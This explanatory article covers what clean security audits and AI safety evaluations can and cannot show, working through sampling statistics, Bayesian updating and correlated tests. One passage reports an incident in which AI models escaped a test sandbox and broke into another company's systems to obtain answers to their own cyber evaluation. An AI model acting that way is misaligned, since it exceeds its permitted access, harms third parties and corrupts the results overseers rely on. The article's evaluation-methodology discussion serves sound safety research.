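# What a Clean Security Audit or AI Safety Evaluation Shows About Hidden Flaws and Dangerous Capabilities

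## Why finding a flaw proves more than finding none

A security audit examines a computer system for flaws that would let someone read, change or disrupt what they should not. An AI safety evaluation tests an artificial intelligence model, often before its developer releases it, for abilities or tendencies that could lead to serious harm. In both, finding a problem proves more than finding none. A working attack proves that the system is open to attack, while a search that finds nothing could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the searchers missed it.

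### The kinds of test

In a code audit, reviewers read a program's source code to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone violate the system's security policy. They need the code, the design documents and plenty of time. According to the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, reviewers usually start with the architecture (can an attacker guess a session identifier, or insert database commands through a web page?), move on to programming errors such as memory overflows, and then work through a list of rarer flaws such as weak cryptographic keys. Their report lists each flaw they found and its location in the code.

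Penetration testers attack a system rather than read through it. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, issued in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testers who imitate real attackers, often against live systems. They agree on rules and goals with the owner, gather information about the target, and try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. When they gain access to another part of the network, they gather more information and try again. Their report describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends repairs. NIST's glossary entry on *penetration testing* adds that testers typically work "under specific constraints". For instance, the owner may forbid certain tools or allow attacks only on certain days.

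Fuzzing automates the search for flaws by running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other violations. It needs a runnable copy of the program, computing time, and usually some sample inputs to vary. It outputs the inputs that made the program fail, which a developer can replay.

In an AI red-team exercise, testers receive a list of things a model should not do and try one prompt after another to make it do them. The term came from military war games by way of cybersecurity. Testers need access to the model and skills suited to the harm in question, and they report the unwanted outputs they obtained and how they obtained them. Participants in a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that the practice has no agreed best methods (Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University [CSET], 2025). The line between red-teaming and capability elicitation,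 which means bringing out what a model can do, is also unclear, and people often use the two terms interchangeably.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the usual subjects: cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research, and unconstrained autonomy. Evaluators start from a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route, and choose tasks that represent steps along that route. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of novices simulating the core steps of a biological attack with and without the model, so that evaluators can measure how much the model raises their success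 rate. Evaluators then report these rates and compare them with a threshold if the developer set one in advance.

### What "pass" means

A program passes a test when nothing goes wrong, but a model passes a capability task by solving it, which is alarming if the task was to break into a computer. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* uses "pass" in the second sense when it discusses "pass@10", a common notation for counting a problem as solved if any of a model's ten attempts works. The same article quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a set of hacking puzzles it regarded as "rule-out evaluations". A developer using the puzzles this way hopes the model will fail, because a model that could not solve them consistently was unlikely to be of real help in a cyber operation.

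"The model passed its dangerous-capability evaluation" can mean that the model solved nearly all of the tasks or almost none. The neutral terms *finding* and *clean result* avoid this ambiguity. A *finding* is a flaw or capability that a test has demonstrated and that others can reproduce. A *clean result* is an outcome in which the testers found no flaw or dangerous capability. For a program, that is a test suite with no failures. For a model, it is a run of failed tasks, or too few successes to reach the threshold.

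### One example against every case

One example proves the existential claim that a program has a flaw, but no list of harmless examples proves the universal claim that it has none, because that claim covers every input, in every internal state the program can reach, from every attacker. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, classes software testing and fuzzing as existential because they observe only some of a program's executions, while security concerns all of them. He cites Suricata, an open-source network intrusion detection system. Its developers had fuzzed it for years when a careful manual audit found a division by zero in a single line that could have let an attacker disable the system.

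The universal claim also covers kinds of harm that no tester has thought of. Böhme's example is Markup, the image tool that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. In 2023, researchers found that its saved files still contained the parts of pictures that users had cropped out. Nobody had tested for this because nobody had written down that cropping must delete the data.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extends the point to time. An observer who sees a system fail can declare it insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. He adds that nobody can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure, a consequence that security advisers tend to overlook. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not disprove the warning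 that such passwords are unsafe.

The same logic applies to AI models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a completed task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but that evaluations cannot set an upper bound, because further training, better tools or new prompts might let the same model succeed where it failed before. The Singapore Consensus similarly says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

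### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of the asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, but most people who quote it leave out the argument that led to it. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) begins with a circuit in his university's computer that was documented as able to multiply any two 27-bit integers. Checking all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would need. Testing a sample was not enough, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

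As a corollary, he wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". The argument applies to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, seeing only what goes in and what comes out. Dijkstra concluded that one should open the box and reason about its structure. He repeated the remark a few months later in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970). In mathematics, he observed there, everyone accepts that a single counter-example refutes a conjecture, yet the author of a failed program will plead that the failure was only a very special case.

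### Two 64-bit numbers

Computers have become much faster since 1970, so the sum is worth doing again. Take a program that reads two 64-bit numbers and computes something from them. Each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the pair has 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a machine runs a billion tests a second, which is generous for most real software. It completes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tests a year and needs

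2¹²⁸ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10²² years

to try every pair, close to 800 billion times the age of the universe. A billion such machines working together would still need about 800 times that age. Smaller inputs give a very different picture:

| Input | Number of cases | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 208 days |
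| One 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A thousand such machines could now check every input to Dijkstra's multiplier in five hours. His argument still holds because each added bit doubles the work. The table also assumes that earlier inputs don't affect how the program handles later ones. If they do, the tester has to try sequences of inputs as well.

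The number in the last row also comes up in a realistic case, the login screen in Irvine's *Security: Where Testing Fails*. An eight-character user name and an eight-character password together make sixteen bytes, or 128 bits. Irvine supposes that a saboteur has built in one name and password that give complete control of the system, encrypted both so that they can't be read in the code, and put the check in an altered sound-card driver that monitors the keyboard. On her rounded figures, a billion machines each running ten million tests a second would take 10¹⁴ years to try every combination; without the rounding it is nearer 10¹⁵. Access to the code may not help much. Irvine recalls a 1960s team that told the developers of an operating system it had planted something in their product, and the developers could not find it.

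Irvine traces the difficulty to the kind of requirement involved. A tester can check that a bank's software carries out transactions, but security is about what a system will *not* do, and no specification lists the unwanted behaviour. The penetration testers she describes therefore work from guesses. They list flaws that the system might have, rank them by probability, gravity and the effort of checking, try to confirm the leading ones, and ask whether a confirmed flaw suggests others of its kind. Because this work could go on forever, the team decides in advance when to stop, perhaps after finding one flaw or after three weeks. If the limit is three weeks, a clean result means only that the team confirmed no flaw in that time.

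### Where the asymmetry gives way

In practice, a reported flaw doesn't always prove that a system is vulnerable. Automatic vulnerability scanners look only for signs that a flaw may exist. NIST warns of their high false positive rates, and its testers confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Some program analysers err on the side of caution and report flaws that don't exist, and Böhme notes that a developer may then overlook the real one among the false alarms. A real flaw can also be useless to an attacker, because no input reaches the faulty line or another defence stands in the way. But "nobody can exploit this" is again a universal claim, and a tester who tried and failed to exploit the flaw has only a clean result as evidence for it.

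Reported successes of AI models need the same scrutiny. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a 2026 incident in which, by OpenAI's account, the company's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the solutions to their own cyber evaluation. A score obtained that way doesn't measure skill at the set problems, but the break-in is itself a finding, and arguably a more serious one than the test was designed to detect.

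Testing can sometimes show that bugs are absent, and Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, collects such cases in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If the set of inputs is small, one can try them all. If it is infinite but users care only about part of it, such as dates within 10,000 years of today, testing all of that part may be enough. And if one can prove that the inputs in a certain class either all pass or all fail, a single test settles the class. Such a proof requires looking inside the program, as Dijkstra recommended. Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for all inputs, though the proof covers only what the specification contains.

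Testing a language model on every possible prompt is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁴⁰ different prompts of eight pieces. When safety engineers cannot prove that a flaw is absent, they argue for its absence using several kinds of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists formal analysis, testing, operational experience, design rationale, process assurance and independent assessment. The review criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost exclusively on behavioural tests in its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

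### No proof of absence, some evidence of it

A clean result can be strong evidence that a flaw is absent, even though, as Dijkstra remarked, it can't prove it. Suppose a tester feeds random pairs of 64-bit numbers to the program for a year, at a billion pairs a second, and sees no failure. A flaw that showed on one pair in a million would be expected to appear within about a thousandth of a second, so the clean year practically rules it out. But the year's tests covered only about 10⁻²² of the possible pairs, so they barely change the probability of a flaw that shows on a single pair, like Irvine's hidden login. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the clean result would be if the flaw were there, compared with how probable it would be if the flaw were not. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

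Evaluators can apply this by making weaker claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* argues that current evaluations readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot. The paper proposes replacing "the model cannot do this" with the claim that the model's success rate is below a numerical threshold, and testing that claim on independent trials. Herley's argument allows the same approach, since a prediction that a system will fail can be refuted once it includes a date.

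Barnett and Thiergart are less hopeful. They think a failure to bring out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the model. The two positions are partly compatible. Repeated trials can bound, perhaps very tightly, how often a model succeeds with the evaluators' prompts and tools, but more trials of the same kind cannot show whether that bound holds for someone with better prompts and tools.

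## How far a clean result should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change a belief. Suppose that a system either has a flaw (F) or has none (N), and that an audit of it comes back clean (C). The probabilities of the two states after the audit are

P(F | C) = P(C | F) × P(F) ÷ P(C)

P(N | C) = P(C | N) × P(N) ÷ P(C)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(C), which is awkward to work out directly:

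P(F | C) ÷ P(N | C) = [P(C | F) ÷ P(C | N)] × [P(F) ÷ P(N)]

The last bracket holds the odds of a flaw before the audit, and the left-hand side holds the odds after it. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio. An audit misses a flaw with probability 1 − detection rate and leaves a sound system alone with probability 1 − false-alarm rate, so for a clean result

likelihood ratio = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

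A ratio of 1 means the clean result is no evidence. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the flaw is absent.

### One clean audit, then two

Suppose 100 of 200 systems have a flaw, so the prior probability of a flaw is 50%. Auditors detect the flaw in 60% of flawed systems and never raise a false alarm, so they give clean results to all 100 sound systems and 40 flawed ones. The probability that a system with a clean result has a flaw is therefore 40 in 140, or 29%. A second, independent team audits those 140 systems and also misses 40% of the flawed ones. Now 16 flawed systems and 100 sound ones have passed both audits, and the probability falls to 16 in 116, or 14%.

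The prior matters as much as the audit. Someone who was 90% sure of a flaw should still be 78% sure after one clean audit, and someone who started at 10% should end at about 4%. False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the auditors reported flaws in a fifth of the sound systems, only 80 of the 100 sound systems would pass. Flawed systems would then make up 40 of the 120 clean results, so the probability of a flaw after one clean audit would be 33%. If there are no false alarms, a single reported flaw raises the probability to 100%, whatever the prior.

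How far a clean audit should change belief depends heavily on the audit's detection rate. One clean audit would lower a 50% probability of a flaw to 5% if the detection rate were 95%, but only to 47% if it were 10%. Audit reports seldom state a detection rate, and measuring one takes some work, such as planting flaws and counting how many the audit finds.

### Flaws that every auditor misses

The step from 29% to 14% assumed that the second team would still have a 60% chance of finding a flaw that the first team had missed. That figure is often too high, because auditors read the same textbooks, run the same tools and work through similar checklists.

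Suppose instead that a quarter of possible flaws are invisible to every auditor and that each team finds any of the others 80% of the time. The average detection rate is still 60% (three quarters of 80%), so after one clean audit nobody could tell this case from the earlier one. A flaw now survives n audits with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2ⁿ, and the two cases soon part:

| Clean audits | Probability of a flaw, independent audits | Probability of a flaw, a quarter invisible |
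|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 1% | 20.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% |

No number of clean audits can lower the probability that a system is flawed below 20%, because 25 of the original 100 flawed systems will always pass, as will the 100 sound ones. After the second audit, nearly nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from flaws that this kind of audit can't detect, so a third would be mostly a waste of money, though a different kind of test might be very useful.

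This can happen even when no flaw is completely invisible. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of being found, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is again 60%, but two clean audits leave a 20% chance of a flaw rather than 14%. The first clean audit mostly rules out easy flaws, so any flaw that remains is probably a hard one that the second team is also likely to miss.

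Experiments with programmers provide evidence of the same effect. In the best-known one, by Knight and Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version was run on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two would rarely have failed on the same input, but Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that joint failures were common enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Part of the reason is that different people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so even if the programmers share nothing, one version's failure on an input is a sign that the input is hard and that other versions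 may fail on it too. The experiment tested programmers rather than auditors, but the second explanation should carry over, since some flaws are surely harder to spot than others.

### The rule of three

Evaluators of AI models usually run many small trials rather than one or two large audits. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no harmful answer in n prompts is

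(1 − p)ⁿ

As p grows, a clean result becomes less and less probable. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which it has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of n prompts produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. After 2,100, it is 0.14%.

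The same formula can be used to work out how many trials a test needs. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, apply it to software that estimates whether a shopper is under age. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 clean trials, below 0.5% takes 598, and below 0.2% takes 1,497. They treat these figures as a rule of thumb because the formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, whereas a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old is.

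"95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had a probability of at most 5%. Concluding that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound would again require a prior. Even a rate of 0.57% would produce 5,700 harmful answers a day in a service that answered a million such prompts daily.

### Kaur's likelihood ratio

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) combines trial counts with Bayes' rule. It is a single-author preprint from a security company's research group. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary (the rule of three dates from 1983). The harm rates are assumptions based on a few published estimates. The paper is useful because it works out what the mathematics implies for the test suites that AI developers use.

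Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, and that it is some fraction r of p. She mostly sets r to one half, because developers most often claim to have halved a rate. After n clean trials the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If someone thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean run on all 520 gives Λ₀ = 0.77 and lowers their belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result gives Λ₀ = 0.07 and lowers that belief from 50% to about 7%.

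To reach a chosen ratio τ, a tester needs approximately

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)]

prompts, so each tenfold drop in the harm rate calls for ten times as many. Kaur's exact figures for r = ½ are:

| Higher harm rate p | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | To make a clean result less than 5% likely at rate p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
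| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size are large enough to reliably detect harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but far too small for harms that occur once in ten thousand. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts would complete AdvBench without misbehaving 59% of the time.

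Kaur's two theorems restate the table for a fixed budget. If an evaluation can use at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only for harm rates above about 1 in 72,000, however varied the prompts. She doesn't claim that the rate of help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, falls below this threshold, because nobody has good estimates of such rates. The budget is also an assumption, and a larger one would lower the threshold.

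The line also depends on r. Telling one harm rate from half that rate (r = 0.5) is hard, but some users of a clean result want to answer an easier question, whether the model does this once in a thousand prompts or never. Setting r to zero halves the sample sizes for the rarer harms, and 520 clean prompts then give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77. Comparing two models is harder still. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and AdvBench's 520 prompts give only a 23% chance.

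### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur also asks which carries more evidence, a clean result or a single failure. With one harmful answer among n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

Whichever of Λ₀ and Λ₁ lies further from 1, on a logarithmic scale, is the stronger evidence. They are equally strong at a harm rate of about

ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)]

which for 520 prompts and r = ½ is 0.133%, or 1 in 750. For rarer harms the single failure is the stronger evidence. For more frequent harms the clean result is stronger, and at a rate of 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure.

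This reverses the asymmetry between finding something and finding nothing only in a narrow band of rates, from about 1 in 750 to 1 in 375, where a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model. Kaur points out that a single failure favours the safer hypothesis whenever the rate is more than twice the crossing rate. At a rate of 1 in 100, for example, one would expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and at 1 in 200 between two and three. A single harmful answer is therefore also evidence for the lower rate. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.15, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.07.

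The comparison also covers only how often the model does harm. Kaur treats whether the model can do harm at all as a separate question, which no clean benchmark result settles.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume independent trials, but the people who build benchmarks often write a few templates and produce many variants of each. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by

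1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With ten variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274. With 25 variants they count as 153. Kaur calls the correction a first approximation and recommends a fuller model of the clusters for published bounds, but its direction is certain: positive correlation always makes a clean result more likely for a harmful model, and so weaker as evidence.

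She gives a case in which the reader cannot make the correction. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. If each prompt is a trial, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so a reader would want to know the harm rate per response.

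When red-teamers adapt each prompt to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before. One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose that a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as a passive benchmark would give with about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence at all. To judge how much a clean result shows, testers therefore need to know how often the attack works on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones.

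These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements, and the formula gives too much weight to repeated tests. Five independent failed campaigns at 90% and 10% would cut the odds of danger by a factor of 59,000. But if even one dangerous model in a hundred resists this kind of attack every time, the factor drops to about 59, for the same reason that clean audits got stuck at 20%.

### Attackers choose their inputs

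A bound on the harm rate applies to the average over the kind of prompts that the testers used. It carries over to other prompts only if the model behaves the same way on them. Kaur describes the most general case, in which all the harmful behaviour occurs on inputs that the test almost never includes but that users submit all the time. The test then comes back clean, and the harm rate in use can be anything up to 100%.

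Kaur also compared the prompts in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is a reason for caution in applying benchmark results to everyday use, but it may be less relevant to attackers, whose prompts could look much more like the benchmarks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare.

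Reliability engineers try to avoid the problem by drawing test inputs from the system's *operational profile*, the mix of inputs it will meet in service. This is difficult even for accidental failures. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the next. An attacker makes the problem much worse by choosing the inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain odd string of characters, which appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion. The average harm rate is then one in a billion, and a test of 100,000 ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss the flaw, but someone who knows the string will succeed every time. Irvine's hidden login is an extreme case.

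An attacker who knows nothing about the system can keep trying until something works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then by the rule of three, 3 ÷ p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who has seen no harmful output from 520 prompts can rule out harm rates above 0.57% with 95% confidence. But at exactly that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding. Real attackers learn from each reply, so they should need fewer attempts. They may also need only one success, which they can share with others. A low average rate therefore gives little assurance against attacks, though it gives some against accidents.

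### Failure rates too low to test

The average failure rate is the right quantity for an aircraft's flight controls, because nobody is choosing inputs to cause a crash. The problem is that the required rate is so low. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even this leaves about a 10% chance that one of the many critical systems on board will cause at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

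In 1993 Butler and Finelli, then at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test for failure rates this low. In their example, a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. By the rule of three, establishing the rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

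Fixing the bugs found during testing doesn't help enough. In one program Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the trend and found that the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but that the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. Total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testing finds frequent bugs first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

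A system that runs three separately written versions of a program and takes a majority vote can fail when two versions fail together. That would be very rare if the versions failed independently, but testers can't confirm independence without observing joint failures or waiting long enough to know that there are none. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If they were independent, the system would fail about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But suppose two versions actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A century of testing would most likely pass without a joint failure, and anyone who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

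Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by way of Bayes' rule. They consider an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate beforehand and then sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. To be even this confident about the next billion hours, an observer must already have seen a billion clean ones. A stronger prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on the prior. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must in effect have believed it before starting.

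Such a belief needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found little. For example, a company might point out that ten earlier products from the same process all met the target. An assessor who started with no view of the process would then give the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target, which is far too high for an airliner. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the new product is like the earlier ones.

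The limit is looser for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that software receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, and software receiving one a month would need 16 days, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They thought these figures optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Such systems also fall outside the real-time control that concerned them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

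### Assuming the worst prior

Because so much depends on the prior, an assessor has to be able to defend it, but few people can defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the probabilities for which there is good evidence. The method then takes every prior distribution consistent with those probabilities, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable answer.

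*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example of safety software that acts only on demand. The assessor is 75% sure that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000 and wants to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent and all succeed, the worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, where a good system is least likely to pass, and the other 25% at 1 in 10,000, where an inadequate system is most likely to pass. Even with this prior, confidence that the software meets the target rises with every clean test, to 88% after 10,000 and 99% after 36,000.

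Salako and Zhao then let the assessor doubt that the tests are independent. They use a simple model with a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows directly on another. If this probability is 1, the tests either all succeed or all fail. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would then produce a clean record with probability 0.9999, however long the tests went on. Working their example through with a 5% prior probability that the outcomes are positively correlated gives:

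| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | More than 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |

Past a certain point, more clean tests lower the assessor's confidence, because the record becomes too good to be likely even from the system the assessor hoped for. Suppose the assessor hoped for software that fails on average once in 100,000 demands. It would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, so a test that can't detect failures becomes the more likely explanation.

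The correlation has ordinary causes that can make every test in the series miss the same failures. The test cases may all be easy, or the program that generates them may never produce the kind of input that causes failures. The checker may also mark wrong outputs as correct.

These figures are worst cases, which makes them less paradoxical than they look. They rest on two assumptions, that correlation occurs only in inadequate systems and that a good system's failure rate is no better than 1 in 100,000. An assessor with evidence against either assumption would get a less extreme result. If the 75% is confidence that the software has no faults at all, as it might be for a very simple program, confidence never falls and instead rises towards 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or 94%. The remaining 6% is the same kind of doubt as the 20% in the audit example.

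The 1-in-10,000 limit was the target for a secondary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. If tests are independent, about 46,000 clean ones would support it with 99% confidence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) applied a 5% doubt about independence to this target, starting from three different full priors. The conservative confidence again rose and then fell towards zero as clean tests accumulated. The more confident the assessor was at the start, the longer the conservative confidence stayed close to the figure calculated by assuming independence. Suspecting that tests might be *negatively* correlated, with failures and successes tending to alternate, made no visible difference.

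In the same model, a few failures can help the assessor become confident in a system. If the system fails once and then succeeds on a very large number of tests, the outcomes can't be perfectly correlated, and the failure also proves that the test can detect failures. If the assessor had enough confidence in the system to begin with, that confidence can then rise towards certainty, whereas an unbroken run of successes would have lowered it. But after each failure, the assessor needs many more successful tests.

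## Why flaws survive years of testing and audit

A flaw can survive years of clean tests for four reasons. The flawed code may have been out of scope, so nobody examined it. It may have been in scope, but no test ran it. Tests may have run it many times without the rare values that make it fail. Or somebody may have read the flawed lines, or even made them fail, without recognising the flaw. More testing of the same kind helps with some of these causes but does very little about others.

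Which cause is likely depends on how testers search. Most searches use fuzzing, static analysis or manual review, and large projects use all three.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer usually generates its inputs from a few valid ones, such as short video files for a video player. It copies one of them, changes the copy at random and runs the program on the result, often thousands of times a second. Most modern fuzzers also record which branches of the code each input reaches. When a changed input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that input and changes it further. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that this feedback lets the fuzzer get gradually deeper into the code.

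A crash reveals a flaw to testers, but many memory errors don't cause one. A program that reads slightly past the end of a block of memory usually keeps running. Testers therefore build the program with a *sanitizer*, which adds checks throughout the code and stops the program at the first forbidden memory access. A sanitizer's reports are very reliable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Anthropic, mentions that they sent 112 bugs in the Firefox browser to its developers after using such checks, and that all 112 were real.

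A fuzzer misses flaws it has no check for. Google's Markup tool left the cropped-out parts of pictures in its files without crashing or accessing invalid memory, so a sanitizer would not have detected the flaw. A fuzzer also misses flaws in code that its inputs don't reach. If a program rejects every file with a wrong checksum, nearly every random change to a valid file makes the program reject it before the code behind the check runs. White-box fuzzers get past some of these barriers by treating the conditions along a path through the code as equations and solving them for an input, but this takes far more computing per input.

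### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. It works out the orders in which the instructions can run and tracks facts along those paths, for instance that a number came from the network or that a pointer may be null. It then compares these facts with a set of rules. One rule might forbid using a number from the network as a length until the program has checked it. A detection is a warning that a line may break a rule, and a developer has to decide whether the warning is right.

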